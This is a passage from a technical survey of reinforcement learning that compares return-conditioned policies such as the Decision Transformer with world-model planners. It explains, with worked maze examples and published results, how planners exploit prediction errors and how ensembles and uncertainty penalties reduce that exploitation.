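| Centre | 0.9 | Left |
| Left corridor | 1 | Left |
| Centre | 0.72 | Down |
| Bottom corridor | 0.8 | Down |
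| Centre | 0 | Right |
| Right corridor | 0 | Right |

The walk to the water is as useful an example as the others, because it shows how to obtain no apples. At test time, an episode goes as follows:

1. The user asks for 0.9 at the centre. The matching example went left, so the agent goes left. It receives nothing.
2. The program updates the request. It subtracts the reward just received and divides by the discount, because the remaining reward is now one step closer: (0.9 − 0) / 0.9 = 1.
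3. In the left corridor, with a request for 1, the agent steps left and receives the apple. The request falls to 0 and the episode ends.

Upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer do not discount rewards, so they update the target return by subtracting the reward just received. An agent asked for 5 points that receives 2 is asked for 3 at the next step.

### How much, but not what

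A user can ask this agent for 0.9, 0.72 or 0 apples, but not for water. Asking for 0 apples sends the agent to the water only because every other exit has apples. If the maze had a fourth, empty exit, the agent would choose between that exit and the water in the same proportions as the recorded runs. To make the agent seek water, the designer would have to label the runs by the water obtained and train it again.

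The slot can hold several quantities if the designer records them. Schmidhuber's version allows a list of rewards and costs, such as energy and pain, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such requests can handle several objectives at once. If apples and water were recorded separately, the labels at the centre would be (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.72, 0.72), and a request for (0, 0.9) would send the agent right. The user can then request what they want, as long as the designer recorded it before training.

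Such a request still differs from giving weights to an agent with successor features. A user who gives weights of (1, 1) states a preference and leaves the agent to find the best available combination. With a return-conditioned agent, the user has to know that (0.72, 0.72) is available and ask for it.

### Whether agents follow the request

A trained network may still ignore the request. When Srivastava and colleagues appended the request to the state, results were very inconsistent. They solved this by having the request multiply signals inside the network, which makes the request hard to ignore. Kumar and colleagues also found that multiplication worked better.

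One agent with this design, trained to land a simulated spacecraft, obtained returns that closely followed the requested ones, with a correlation of about 0.98. It kept the ability to do worse on request even though most of its later training used runs close to the maximum return. Some other agents did not produce very low returns when asked. Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation on every task they tested, and an almost perfect match on some, including the video game Pong.

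Requests for a return higher than any in the record have less predictable results. The fraction that defines the behaviour function becomes 0/0, so the data do not determine an answer, and the network's output depends on how it generalizes. Chen and colleagues report that on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, they could request more than the best recorded return, and conclude that the Decision Transformer can sometimes extrapolate. Kumar and colleagues likewise write that such generalization may or may not succeed.

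The online methods depend on requesting slightly higher returns than before to discover better behaviour. Srivastava and colleagues drew each new request from a range that started at the average return of the best recorded runs and ended one standard deviation above it. For evaluation, they requested only the average, capped at an estimate of the highest achievable return.

### The gamble

Chance causes a more basic problem. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise, so its average reward is −4. The training data contains both actions equally often.

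Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show what a perfectly trained policy does:

π(a|s, R) = β(a|s) × P(R|s, a) / P(R|s)

β(a|s) is how often the recorded runs chose action a in state s, P(R|s, a) is how often that choice led to return R, and P(R|s) is how often R occurred overall. For a request of 5, the risky action gets a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The other requests work out the same way:

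| Requested return | Probability of gambling | Average return obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −5 | 1 | −4 |

The policy behaves identically whether it is asked for the best outcome or the worst. More data would not help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data. A Q-learning agent would value the two actions at 1 and −4 and take the safe one.

Asking for a lower return solves this gamble, but in some environments no request works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which every run returns either 0 or 1. Suppose that the good action succeeds 90% of the time but appears in 10% of the recorded runs, while the bad action succeeds 10% of the time and appears in the other 90%. Successes from each action then make up 9% of all runs. A policy asked for a return of 1 therefore chooses the two actions equally often and succeeds half the time, although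 always choosing the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

### When the method is sound

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee under three conditions:

- The requested return occurs in the record with at least probability α from every starting state.
- The environment is nearly deterministic. Each action has one usual reward and next state, and the chance of anything else is at most ε.
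- The request falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the request by at most:

ε(1/α + 2)H²

In a fully deterministic environment ε is 0, so an agent asked for the best possible return obtains it if that return appears in the record. In the gamble, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05. The bound is then 2.2, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible return is 1.

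The first condition can be hard to meet even in a deterministic environment, because the policy learns from the returns of whole runs and so needs recorded runs that went well from beginning to end. The paper constructs one with episodes of H steps where learning the right first move takes about 10^(H/2) recorded runs, or ten billion when H is 20. Value learning avoids this problem by combining good steps from different runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned policies cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data.

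They saw the same failure in a simple navigation task. The agent earned 1 for each step inside a goal region and lost 1 for each step in a ring around it, and the data came from random walks. Walks that reached the goal usually spent more steps in the ring than in the goal region, so hardly any had a positive return, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to achieve one. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, the agents did well.

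Collecting new data and training again can correct some of the errors due to chance. In the example with the 90% and 10% success rates, suppose the agent is conditioned on a return of 1 in every new run and trains only on the latest runs. The good action's share then rises from 10% to 50%, 90% and 99% over three rounds.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that such repetition leads to optimal policies in deterministic environments and close to optimal ones in nearly deterministic environments. For unlimited repetition, the result for nearly deterministic environments requires either special conditions or a policy that always keeps some randomness, which itself lowers performance. In environments further from deterministic, an arbitrarily small change in the dynamics can make the agent's success rate jump. The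 proofs cover finite environments and do not account for errors from limited data or the network.

"Optimal" here means most likely to fulfil the request, which can differ from obtaining a high return. If the gamble's chance of winning fell from 10% to 0.1%, the environment would be almost deterministic, but a policy asked for 5 would still always gamble. This would be correct, because gambling is the only way to get 5. The mistake is to ask for 5 when the aim is a high average return.

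### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove that an agent trained in this way can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing the outcome reveals nothing about the environment's chance events. A return of 5 reveals that the gamble succeeded, so they make the request refer instead to the average return of the behaviour in a run, which meets the condition.

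Their method, ESPER, has three stages:

1. One network sorts the recorded runs into groups, while a second tries to predict each next state from the group and the run so far. The first network has to choose groups that do not help the second, but that do help to predict the agent's actions. Without the last requirement, it could put every run in the same group.
2. Another network learns the average return of each group.
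3. A return-conditioned policy trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gamble, all the risky runs would form one group with an average return of −4, and all the safe runs would form another with an average return of 1. A user could then request −4 or 1 and would get that return on average.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. With the best choice of requested return, ESPER won 81% of games, compared with 57% for the Decision Transformer and 70% for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-learning method for offline data. Increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million steps, did not improve the Decision Transformer. ESPER has to learn a good model of the environment's dynamics, and its first stage can be sensitive to training settings.

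### Comparisons with value learning

Early results were mixed. Upside-down reinforcement learning beat standard methods on some tasks and learned much more slowly on others. Kumar and colleagues found that their method performed clearly worse than the best algorithms of the time. Their method did better when the request specified how much each action should improve on the agent's usual behaviour in that state, but this version needs a learned value function.

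The Decision Transformer looked stronger. On nine datasets of simulated running and hopping robots, where 100 is an expert's score, it averaged 74.7 and CQL averaged 63.9. It also performed well when Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the end of each episode. On one hopping dataset, its score stayed at about 107, while CQL's fell from 111 to 9.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared return-conditioned policies with two value-learning methods, which did better on most datasets. The difference was largest in mazes where the agent had to combine parts of different runs. The Decision Transformer did best on a hand-manipulation task with only 25 human demonstrations, but the value-learning methods improved on a version with 5,000 expert runs.

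Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, added a simpler method to the comparison, which trains a small ordinary network to imitate only the best runs. On the same kind of robot data with reward only at the end, it averaged 78.2, compared with 75.4 for the Decision Transformer and 40.8 for CQL, and trained about three times faster than the Decision Transformer. On two robot-arm tasks, the success rates were 89%, 86% and 30%, in the same order. They argue that when reward arrives only at the end, the return label does little more than mark which runs were good. For tasks with frequent rewards, they cite earlier work in which CQL did better on the running and hopping robots and the Decision Transformer did better on the robot arms.

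The simpler method learns one policy for high returns and does not take a target return as input. These comparisons therefore measure only the best score, not the ability to obtain a lower return on request. Training on low-return runs can also improve the best score when data are scarce. With 1% of the usual data for the game Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 268, where 100 is a professional player's score. A policy trained to imitate all the runs scored 139, and one trained to imitate only the best tenth scored 29.

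## Planners that accept a new reward function

A planner lets the user change what counts as reward, whereas a return-conditioned policy lets the user change only how much reward the agent should obtain. The planner predicts outcomes with its world model and scores them with whatever reward function the user supplies. In principle, changing its goal therefore takes only a new reward function, but whether that is enough in practice depends on how much of the system was trained using the old reward.

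### Model-predictive control

Most planners of this kind use model-predictive control. At each time step, the agent does the following:

1. It proposes many sequences of actions, each H steps long. H is the planning horizon.
2. It uses the world model to predict the states that each sequence would lead to.
3. It applies the reward function to the predicted states and adds up the discounted rewards.
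4. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence.
5. It observes the result and plans again from there.

Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that replanning after each observation limits the harm from prediction errors and outside disturbances.

Suppose an agent in the three-exit maze has a correct world model and a horizon of 2. From the centre it can enter any of three corridors and then either leave by the exit or turn back, which makes six plans. The three that turn back earn nothing. The other three score as follows:

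| Plan | Predicted result | Apples only | Both equally | Both or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then out | 1 apple | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right, then out | 1 water | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Down, then out | 0.8 of each | 0.72 | 1.44 | 0.9 |

The planner's predictions do not depend on the goal. If the user changes the reward from "apples only" to "both equally", the planner rescores the same predictions and goes down at its next decision, for a return of 1.44. An agent with successor features for an apple policy and a water policy got only 0.9, because it could score only behaviour it had already learned. The planner can also handle a "both or nothing" reward, which those features could not express.

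Real planners are harder to redirect because most of them contain other learned parts besides the dynamics:

| Design | How it chooses actions | What it must relearn for a new reward |
|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Searches the model at every step | The reward predictor |
| Image-goal planners | Search for actions whose predicted result resembles a picture | Nothing, if a picture can show the goal |
| Dreamer | Follows a policy trained inside the model | The reward predictor, policy and value function |
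| MuZero and TD-MPC | Search the model with help from a learned policy and value function | All of these, and possibly the model |

### Searching a learned model

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an agent that learns to control simulated bodies from camera images. It compresses the images it has received into a hidden state, a short list of numbers, and predicts future hidden states without generating images. It has no policy or value network.

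A body with several joints has too many possible plans to list, so PlaNet searches with the cross-entropy method. To choose each action, it draws 1,000 random sequences of 12 actions, keeps the 100 with the highest predicted reward, and draws the next 1,000 from a distribution fitted to those 100. After ten rounds, or 10,000 sequences, it takes the first action of the average plan.

On six tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, PlaNet averaged 816 after 1,000 episodes of experience. The same search averaged 880 when it used the true simulator instead of the learned model, so errors in the model lowered the score by about 7%. D4PG, a strong model-free method, averaged 881 but needed 100,000 episodes.

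PlaNet's search estimates rewards from hidden states, but a user would state a reward in terms of speeds or positions, so PlaNet learns a reward predictor alongside the dynamics. To use a new reward, the designer would have to label recorded states with it and train a new predictor. Hafner and colleagues point out that learned dynamics can be independent of any task, but they did not test swapping the reward. They did train one agent on all six tasks, and it had to infer from the images which task it faced.

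Image-goal planners need no reward predictor. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, the encoder turns it into a hidden state z_g, and the planner looks for the actions that minimize

E[distance(z_H, z_g)]

where z_H is the predicted hidden state at the end of the plan. Examples include DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel. A goal swap takes one new picture, but a picture, like a goal given as a position, cannot convey a preference such as "both equally". The distance can also mislead the planner when the goal is more than H steps away, because the state that looks most like the goal may lie at a dead end.

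A planner with the right goal can still fail if its model predicts the wrong future. In *EpicWorldModel*, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has to find a fridge outside its field of view. A model that predicts a single future may have memorized from training that the fridge is on the right, and will then predict it there even in a kitchen where it is on the left. Their model generates several possible futures for each plan, and the planner gives a bonus to plans whose predicted futures differ, so the robot goes to look. This raised success rates by up to 22% over LeWorldModel in tasks where the agent could see only part of its surroundings.

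### Training a new policy inside the model

Searching thousands of plans before every action is slow. Dreamer, a family of agents that grew out of PlaNet, avoids this search by training a policy and a value function on sequences that its world model generates, and then acting by following the policy. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the world model as task-agnostic and the policy and value function as task-specific. When the reward changes, the agent can keep the world model but has to retrain the policy and value function.

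Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explores without a task. Five small networks each predict what the agent will observe next, and the agent seeks out situations where their predictions disagree, because it has yet to learn about them. When the researchers then supply a reward function, the agent labels its stored experience with the new rewards, trains a reward predictor on the labels, and trains a new policy inside its world model.

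The Plan2Explore paper calls the result zero-shot because the agent does not act in the environment again before evaluation. But the agent does train again, so only the world model passes the goal-swap test. Across 20 control tasks with camera images, Plan2Explore performed nearly as well as a Dreamer agent that had received the task's reward throughout, and it did better at making a one-legged robot hop.

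A further experiment compared Plan2Explore with a Dreamer agent that had the same model design but had collected all its data while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward. Both were then tested on three new behaviours: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. Plan2Explore did well on all of them. The Dreamer agent trained a new policy for each reward but still did about as badly as an agent whose data came from random actions, because its model had learned from data collected for the old goal.

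Dreamer 4 avoids this by learning from people's behaviour. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained its world model on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, with no rewards. They then added a task input, a reward predictor and a policy for 20 tasks, and improved the policy inside the fixed world model. Murphy compares this to the training of large language models, which also learn from a large, varied dataset before reinforcement learning. In 1,000 one-hour games, the agent made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds by learning only from recorded play.

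The policy receives the world model's internal state, but the world model does not receive the task input, so its predictions depend on the agent's actions and not on its task. The researchers added the task labels after the recordings were made, based on what the players had achieved. If the world model received these labels, it might learn to predict a diamond whenever the task was to find one.

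A user can switch Dreamer 4 among its 20 tasks without further training, and the researchers did so during each game to lead the agent step by step towards diamonds. The task input has one position per task, so a twenty-first task would need a new input, rewards and further training. The world model is more flexible. A person playing inside it with a mouse and keyboard attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall and digging a pit, and completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model tested. Because the player took the place of the policy, this was a fairly direct check that the model works for other goals, but only for short tasks, since the model's memory covers 9.6 seconds.

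### Models that predict only what the old reward needed

PlaNet's model learns partly by reconstructing images, so training pushes it to represent things that do not affect the reward. Models trained without reconstruction may leave them out. The best-known example is MuZero, from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019). It matched the superhuman play of the earlier system AlphaZero at three board games without being told their rules, and set a record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

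MuZero turns its observations into a hidden state and predicts how each action changes that state. Training compares its predictions of the reward, value and policy with their targets at each of five imagined steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the state transition has no target of its own. The hidden state need not match the environment's real state or contain enough information to reconstruct it.

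*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 among planners with learned latent models. These two are a milder case because they also train the model to predict its own next hidden state. This gives the transition a target, but reward and value still shape what the hidden state contains.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) explain why such a model can be good enough for one task in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A planner that works with values uses its model only to compute updates of this form:

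T_π v(s) = E[R(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

Here the policy π chooses the action a, and v estimates how good each state is. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same result for every pair of a policy and a function. Either model can then replace the other without changing any plan that uses only those policies and functions.

Suppose the maze has a fourth, empty exit at the top, and such a model confuses it with the water exit. Under "apples only", leaving by either exit brings no apples and ends the episode. Every policy therefore has the same value under this model as under the true one, and more training on apples would never reveal the mistake. If the user then asks for water, the planner goes up and leaves through the empty exit. Training the model to predict water as well would have corrected the mistake.

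Grimm and colleagues prove that this holds generally. The set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the policies and functions become more varied, until only the true model is left. In an environment with a finite number of states and known rewards, this requires as many independent functions as there are states, and policies that cover every action.

A small model has to ignore something, and it does better if it ignores what does not matter for the task. In several small environments, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible, especially when the models were small. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) uses the same idea to explain MuZero's training. However, a model that ignores details irrelevant to one reward can be unsuitable for a new reward that depends on them.

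### How MuZero's model handles unfamiliar behaviour

A new goal usually requires actions that the old policy rarely took. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how well MuZero's model predicts the results of such actions. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They kept the reward the same throughout.

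Even for the agent's own behaviour, predictions became less accurate further ahead. Errors were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take. On both control tasks, models from early in training also made inaccurate predictions about the better policies that the same agent learned later. A longer search will not help find a good policy if the model's predictions do not distinguish it from worse ones.

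He et al. then tested how much the search depended on MuZero's learned policy, which normally steers it towards promising actions. They replaced the value estimates at the end of each line of search with random continuations inside the model, so the search relied only on the model and the policy. When they also removed the policy's guidance, the search did much worse on the pole task than the same search with the true dynamics, and it failed completely on the other two tasks. The learned policy had kept the search to actions where the model was accurate.

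After a reward change, that guidance would point towards the old goal, and removing it would expose the model's errors. This is an inference from the design, because the experiments by He and colleagues didn't change the reward. They also warn against extending their results to methods that train the model on additional targets. The model isn't always this weak. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero searched as effectively as AlphaZero did with the true rules, even when MuZero's searches ran about 100 times as long as in training.

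### Value functions left over from the old goal

A short plan may end before any reward arrives. MuZero and TD-MPC deal with this by adding a learned value for the last predicted state:

Score = R₀ + γR₁ + … + γ^(H−1) R_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

V is the total reward the agent expects after the plan ends. If the user changes R but not V, the planner scores each plan partly by the new goal and partly by the old one.

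Suppose an agent in the original three-exit maze has a correct model, a horizon of 1 and a value function it learned under "apples only". The user changes the reward to "water only". The agent now scores its moves as follows:

| Position and move | Water received | Discounted old value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, left | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Centre, right | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Centre, down | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
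| Left corridor, out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left corridor, back to centre | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The agent walks left because the old value function assigns a high value to the left corridor. Once there, it can see that the exit has no water, so it turns back. At the centre it walks left again, and it repeats this loop without ever leaving the maze. It pursues neither goal competently, although its model and its new reward function are correct.

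With a horizon of 2, the same agent goes right and gets the water, because its plans now reach the exits and it uses the new reward to choose between them. Lengthening the plan helps much less when the reward is far away. With a discount of 0.99, the value at the end of a 12-step plan still has 89% of its full weight.

PlaNet has no value function that could retain the old goal after the reward function is replaced, but it cannot take account of rewards more than 12 steps ahead. The PlaNet paper suggests adding a value function to improve performance, which would also have introduced this problem. Dreamer has a value function but can retrain it for the new reward on trajectories predicted by its model. Another option is a value function that takes the goal as an input, so that changing the goal changes both the predicted rewards and the value estimate.

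### When a world model can be reused

To test whether a world model can be reused for a new goal, a designer can keep the model fixed, discard the old reward predictor, policy and value function, and train a new reward predictor on the model's hidden states. If the new predictor cannot predict the reward in states it has not seen, even with plenty of labelled examples, the hidden state probably lacks something that the goal depends on. Zhu calls a hidden state "control sufficient" if an agent that sees only this state can do as well as one that sees the full history. A hidden state that is control sufficient when the reward is for apples may not be when the reward is for water.

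If the reward predictor is accurate, the designer can plan with the model and compare the result with that of the same search using the true dynamics. A large gap means the model mispredicts the effects of actions the new goal requires. The planner may also have picked a plan because the model wrongly gave it a high score, a problem called model exploitation. Both the PlaNet team and He and colleagues compared learned and true dynamics, but only for the reward used in training. As the cheetah that could only run forward shows, a good result on that reward does not establish that the model can serve another goal.

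## How planners exploit errors in a learned world model

A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted score, so it favours plans that the world model overrates as well as plans that are good. It can therefore exploit the model's errors even when they average out to zero.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a planner has two plans, both truly worth 0, and its model independently rates each one either 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. At least one plan gets the high rating 75% of the time, so the chosen plan's predicted value averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The model's errors average to zero for each plan, so this bias comes from picking the higher rating.

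Now suppose there are n plans, all truly worth 0, with independent prediction errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The highest prediction is below x only if all n predictions are. This has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single prediction is below x. The highest prediction therefore averages:

E[max] = ∫ x n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the density of the normal distribution. The integral has no simple general solution, but numerical methods give these values:

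| Plans compared | Average prediction for the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 |

The values for 10 and 100 plans are from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and the last two rows use a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). Every plan is worth 0, so the predicted value of the chosen plan is entirely error, and this error grows as the planner compares more plans. PlaNet compares 10,000 action sequences before each action, although many of them are similar and so share some of their errors.

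Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof for any set of unbiased predictions. The chosen plan's predicted value is at least as high as the truly best plan's, but its true value is no higher. The chosen plan is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best plan, whose prediction error averages zero. Errors shared across plans reduce the effect. If the model overestimates every plan by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly.

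A longer search can find a better plan even when it increases disappointment. Suppose the plans' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. Then, on average, half of the chosen plan's predicted advantage is real. The best-looking of 100 plans has an average predicted value of 3.5 and an average true value of 1.8. For the best-looking of 1,000 plans, these averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3.

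A longer search can lead a planner to choose a worse plan when its model is much less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose one plan is worth 1 and the model predicts its value exactly. The planner also evaluates unfamiliar plans that are worth 0, and the model's predictions for these have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner chooses wrongly 16% of the time with one unfamiliar plan, 82% of the time with ten, and almost always with 100.

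### Where the errors are largest

Errors grow along a plan because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. If every step adds an error of the same size and enlarges the existing error by 20%, the total error is 3.6 times the single-step error after 3 steps and about 40 times the single-step error after 12.

Errors also tend to be largest where the model had little data, and changing the reward can send the planner there. Suppose an agent in the three-exit maze has practised "apples only" and has nearly always gone left. Its model is right about the left and right exits but wrongly predicts 2 water at the bottom exit. This mistake has no effect under "apples only". If the user changes the reward to "water only", the planner predicts 1.8 for going down and 0.9 for going right. The agent therefore goes down and collects 0.72, when it would have collected 0.9 by going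 right.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested a change of reward in *MOPO*. They recorded a simulated four-legged "ant" while it learned to run straight ahead, then changed the reward to favor running at an angle of 30 degrees. They learned a world model from the recorded data alone and trained a new policy inside it. That policy earned 13.6 in the true simulator, while the average recorded run would have earned 867 under the new reward. With a penalty on uncertain predictions, the same approach earned 2,531, slightly more than the best recorded run.

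In a second test, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah running, and the new reward was for jumping. The policy scored 2,971 without the penalty and 4,017 with it. These results show that a policy can exploit a model's errors after the reward changes, but not how much the change contributed to the exploitation. On a benchmark dataset of a cheetah learning to run, scored with the original reward, the penalty raised the score only from 47 to 53. This comparison only weakly suggests that the new reward made exploitation worse, because the datasets and scoring differ.

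### An agent that cheated in its own learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) described an early case in *World Models*. Their agent had to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained a world model to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die, and trained a small policy entirely inside that model.

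In early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the policy could sometimes make it vanish by moving in a particular way. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy received the model's hidden state as input, which made such tricks easier to find.

The remedy was to make the learned game more random. A setting called temperature controls how widely the model's predictions vary:

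| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the policies with nearly perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, so that row reflects a broken model more than an exploit. Higher temperatures made exploits less reliable, but too much randomness made the game too hard to learn. Finding the best temperature also required scores from the real game, which a designer may not be able to collect safely.

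### Longer searches in recent world models

Newer image-based world models have the same weakness. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran one planning search per problem and executed the current plan after every round of the search. Their main example was DINO-WM on Wall, a task where the agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner used the cross-entropy method, as PlaNet does.

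The plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted distance to the goal kept falling. The researchers also carried out 50 candidate plans from single rounds. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs. By round 20 only 44% did, so the search was choosing plans mostly based on the model's errors.

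Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

The model's predicted cost distinguished these failing plans from good ones barely better than chance, and measures of how unusual the predicted states were did little better. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image. This makes sense because the planner had searched for plans whose predicted end state looked like the goal.

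The failures on Wall came from an unusual fault in the training data, where the stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images. The planner exploited the resulting model errors by choosing actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. More data with the same fault would not have helped. Planners also exploited model errors on other datasets, but the size of the drop on Wall is not typical.

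Gradient-based planning can be even more vulnerable. A neural network's output changes smoothly with its inputs, so a planner can repeatedly calculate how to adjust each action to bring the predicted end state closer to the goal. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found that in a maze task, gradient-based planning reduced the predicted distance to the goal but not the true distance, while the cross-entropy method reduced both.

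They suggest that sampling makes the cross-entropy method more robust, but their measurement used the PointMaze task. Tian and colleagues also found that the method lost none of the problems it had solved on PointMaze, but it lost 52% of those it had solved on Wall, so its robustness depends on the task and the model.

### Ensembles

One defence is to train several models and trust a plan only if it does well in most of them. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced PETS in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. PETS trains five networks on different random samples of the data, and each network predicts a probability distribution over next states. The planner simulates every plan 20 times, using all five networks, and scores it by the average reward.

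If the five networks had independent errors of equal size, averaging would cut the standard deviation from 1 to 0.45. The best-looking of 1,000 worthless plans would then have a predicted value of 1.4 instead of 3.2. Real networks share data and design, so they share errors that averaging does not remove.

On three of the four tasks, the full ensemble performed best and a single network without probabilities performed worst. On the simulated cheetah, PETS needed 8 times less experience than one strong model-free method and 125 times less than another. The ensemble does not account for all of this gain, because PETS also retrains its networks after each trial on the experience its planner has just produced. PETS also needs extra computation to train five networks and simulate each plan 20 times.

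### Penalties for uncertainty

MOPO, the method from the ant experiment, subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, Yu and colleagues prove that the penalized return in the model never exceeds the true return. They also prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as any other policy π, apart from a loss that depends on how uncertain the model is about π:

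true return ≥ return of π − 2λ × (total discounted uncertainty along π's path)

Nobody knows the true error in practice, so MOPO estimates it with the largest standard deviation that any network in its ensemble predicts. The designer tunes λ. Chua and colleagues warn in the PETS paper that these standard deviations can take arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs, which is where the penalty matters most. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that MOPO's estimate has no guarantee.

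The penalty improved the average score on 11 of 12 standard datasets of simulated robots. For a walking robot trained on mixed data, the score rose from 22 to 39, on a scale where an expert scores 100. The exception was a hopping robot trained on data from good and mediocre policies, which scored 56 without the penalty and 24 with it. Plain imitation of the same data scored 112. MOPO also did poorly on data with little variety in its actions. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the same kind of penalty to train policies for physical robots.

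*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a stricter version, MOReL, which labels a state-action pair "unknown" if its ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold. Any simulated run that reaches an unknown pair moves to a state called HALT, stays there and receives a large negative reward.

*MOReL* (2020) proves a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one, and shows that no offline method can improve on this limit in the worst case. Yu and colleagues point out that MOReL's hard threshold ends the simulated run at the first risky step, whereas MOPO's gradual penalty lets an agent take a few such steps to reach familiar states.

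### Shorter predictions and better training data

Predicting only a few steps at a time can also limit compounding errors. MBPO, the method that MOPO builds on, starts each simulated run from a recorded state and stops after a fixed number of steps. A learned value function must then estimate the rewards beyond that point, and it must also fit the new goal. Short runs did not prevent exploitation in the ant experiment, since the policy that earned 13.6 came from MBPO.

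Designers can also correct the model where the planner goes wrong. Agrawal and colleagues ran their gradient planner, carried out its plans in the true simulator, added the results to the training data and retrained the model. They compared this with a second method, adversarial training, which needs no simulator. It looks for small changes to a recorded state and action that most increase the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original next state despite those changes. The table shows success rates when the agent replanned as it went:

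| Task | Gradient planning | With new data from the planner | With adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

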